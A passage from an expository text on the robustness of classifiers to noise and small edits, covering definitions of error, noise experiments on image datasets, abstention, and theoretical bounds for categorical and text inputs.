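The meaning of "error" also changes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues list three definitions used in research on attacks: the prediction differs from the one for the clean input, from the correct label of the clean input, or from the correct label of the corrupted input. All three agree if the clean prediction is right and the corruption doesn't change the correct label. Otherwise they can differ widely. In the earlier blood-pressure example, noise with σ = 5 changes the predicted label of a reading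 of 138 in 34% of cases. These are all errors if the gauge caused the change, but none are if the patient's pressure really changed.

Nobody knows the unavoidable error for photographs, but training and testing a classifier at the same noise level gives an upper estimate. Ford and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 for several values of σ. Test accuracy fell from 96.0% at σ = 0.006 to 62.2% at σ = 0.25, so the unavoidable error at σ = 0.25 is probably no more than about 38%. It may be much lower, because the same network labelled 99.4% of its noisy training images correctly, and more training images would probably have narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy.

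Larger photographs could still be classified under much heavier noise. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, accuracy was 75.9% without noise, 70.9% at σ = 0.2 and 54.0% at σ = 0.8. Noise averages out over the extra pixels, so the σ at which labels can no longer be recovered varies between datasets.

One remedy is to restrict a bound to corruptions under which people can still name the object, as *SwordBench* did by leaving out the highest severity level. This keeps the definition of error sound, but the bound does not cover inputs beyond the cut-off, which a camera in heavy fog will still produce.

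Another remedy is to let the classifier decline to answer. In the 3-and-8 example at σ = 1, suppose the classifier answers only when the noisy image is more than 1 from the halfway boundary. Its errors fall from 5.7% to 0.5% of all images, and it declines 28%. In fault-tolerant computing terms, this trades availability for correctness. Shafahi and colleagues point out that their impossibility theorems also don't apply to a classifier with a "don't know" label, because only a small part of the space then needs an ordinary label. However, an attacker can still make the classifier useless by pushing images into the "don't know" region.

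### Words and categories

A category such as a blood group or a word cannot change slightly. Software often codes a category as a row of zeros with a single 1, so blood group A might be (1, 0, 0, 0) and B (0, 1, 0, 0). Any two different groups are then √2 apart, and adding Gaussian noise produces lists such as (0.93, 0.08, −0.11, 0.02), which do not represent any blood group. A bound for noise with σ = 0.1 therefore concerns inputs that never occur, although it may hold for the classifier as a mathematical function.

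The usual substitute is to count changes. For a table with fixed columns, this is the number of entries that differ. For text, edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Adding a word at the start of a sentence is a single edit, even though nearly every word then differs from the one previously in its position.

Some of the earlier theory carries over. Suppose that each of d entries is replaced independently with probability p. Unlike Gaussian noise, this corruption leaves some inputs untouched, so there is a simple bound that starts from the clean error:

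corrupted error ≤ clean error + 1 − (1 − p)^d.

At p = 1%, the added term is 18% for a sentence of 20 words and 99% for an article of 500 words. The slope bound also has a counterpart. The number of replaced entries has mean dp and variance dp(1 − p), and the covariance argument used for Gaussian noise gives

|de/dp| ≤ √(d · e(1 − e) / (p(1 − p))).

When the error and p are both 10%, raising p by one percentage point can add up to about 4.5 points to the error for a 20-word text and about 22 points for a 500-word text. As before, the bound grows with √d. These bounds hold for any classifier, but they quickly become vacuous as texts get longer.

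Shafahi and colleagues have a worst-case version for images. With U defined as before, at least a share

1 − 2U · exp(−k²/d)

of a class is either misclassified or open to an attack that changes at most k pixels. For U = 1, changing 54 of 784 pixels is enough for 95% of the class, as is changing 745 of 150,528. The underlying inequality needs independent features but not continuous ones, so a similar result holds for categories.

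The bound is of little use for language, where words are far from independent. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible sequences of 20 words. If a class were spread evenly over 10³⁰ sensible sentences, U would be 10⁵⁰. Even with k = 20, when the attacker may replace every word, exp(−k²/d) is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is far too large to offset U, so the bound is vacuous.

Counting edits also ignores the size of each change. "The drug is safe" is one edit away from both "The drug seems safe" and "The drug is unsafe". Only the second edit changes the correct label, so the third assumption can fail after a single edit. A certificate that a classifier's label stays the same after any single edit would be a defect here, because the label should change. When a classifier sorts news articles by topic, as in the test by Zargarbashi and colleagues, inserting one token rarely changes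 the correct label, so the certificate is more meaningful.

Edits can be weighted differently, with a low weight for replacing a word with a near-synonym. The weights then have to come from a dictionary or another network's embeddings, and the bound is only as good as that source. The search for the worst edit also has no gradient across real words to guide it. With a vocabulary of 10,000, a program can test all of the roughly 200,000 single-word substitutions in a 20-word sentence, but there are about 19 billion ways to substitute two words.
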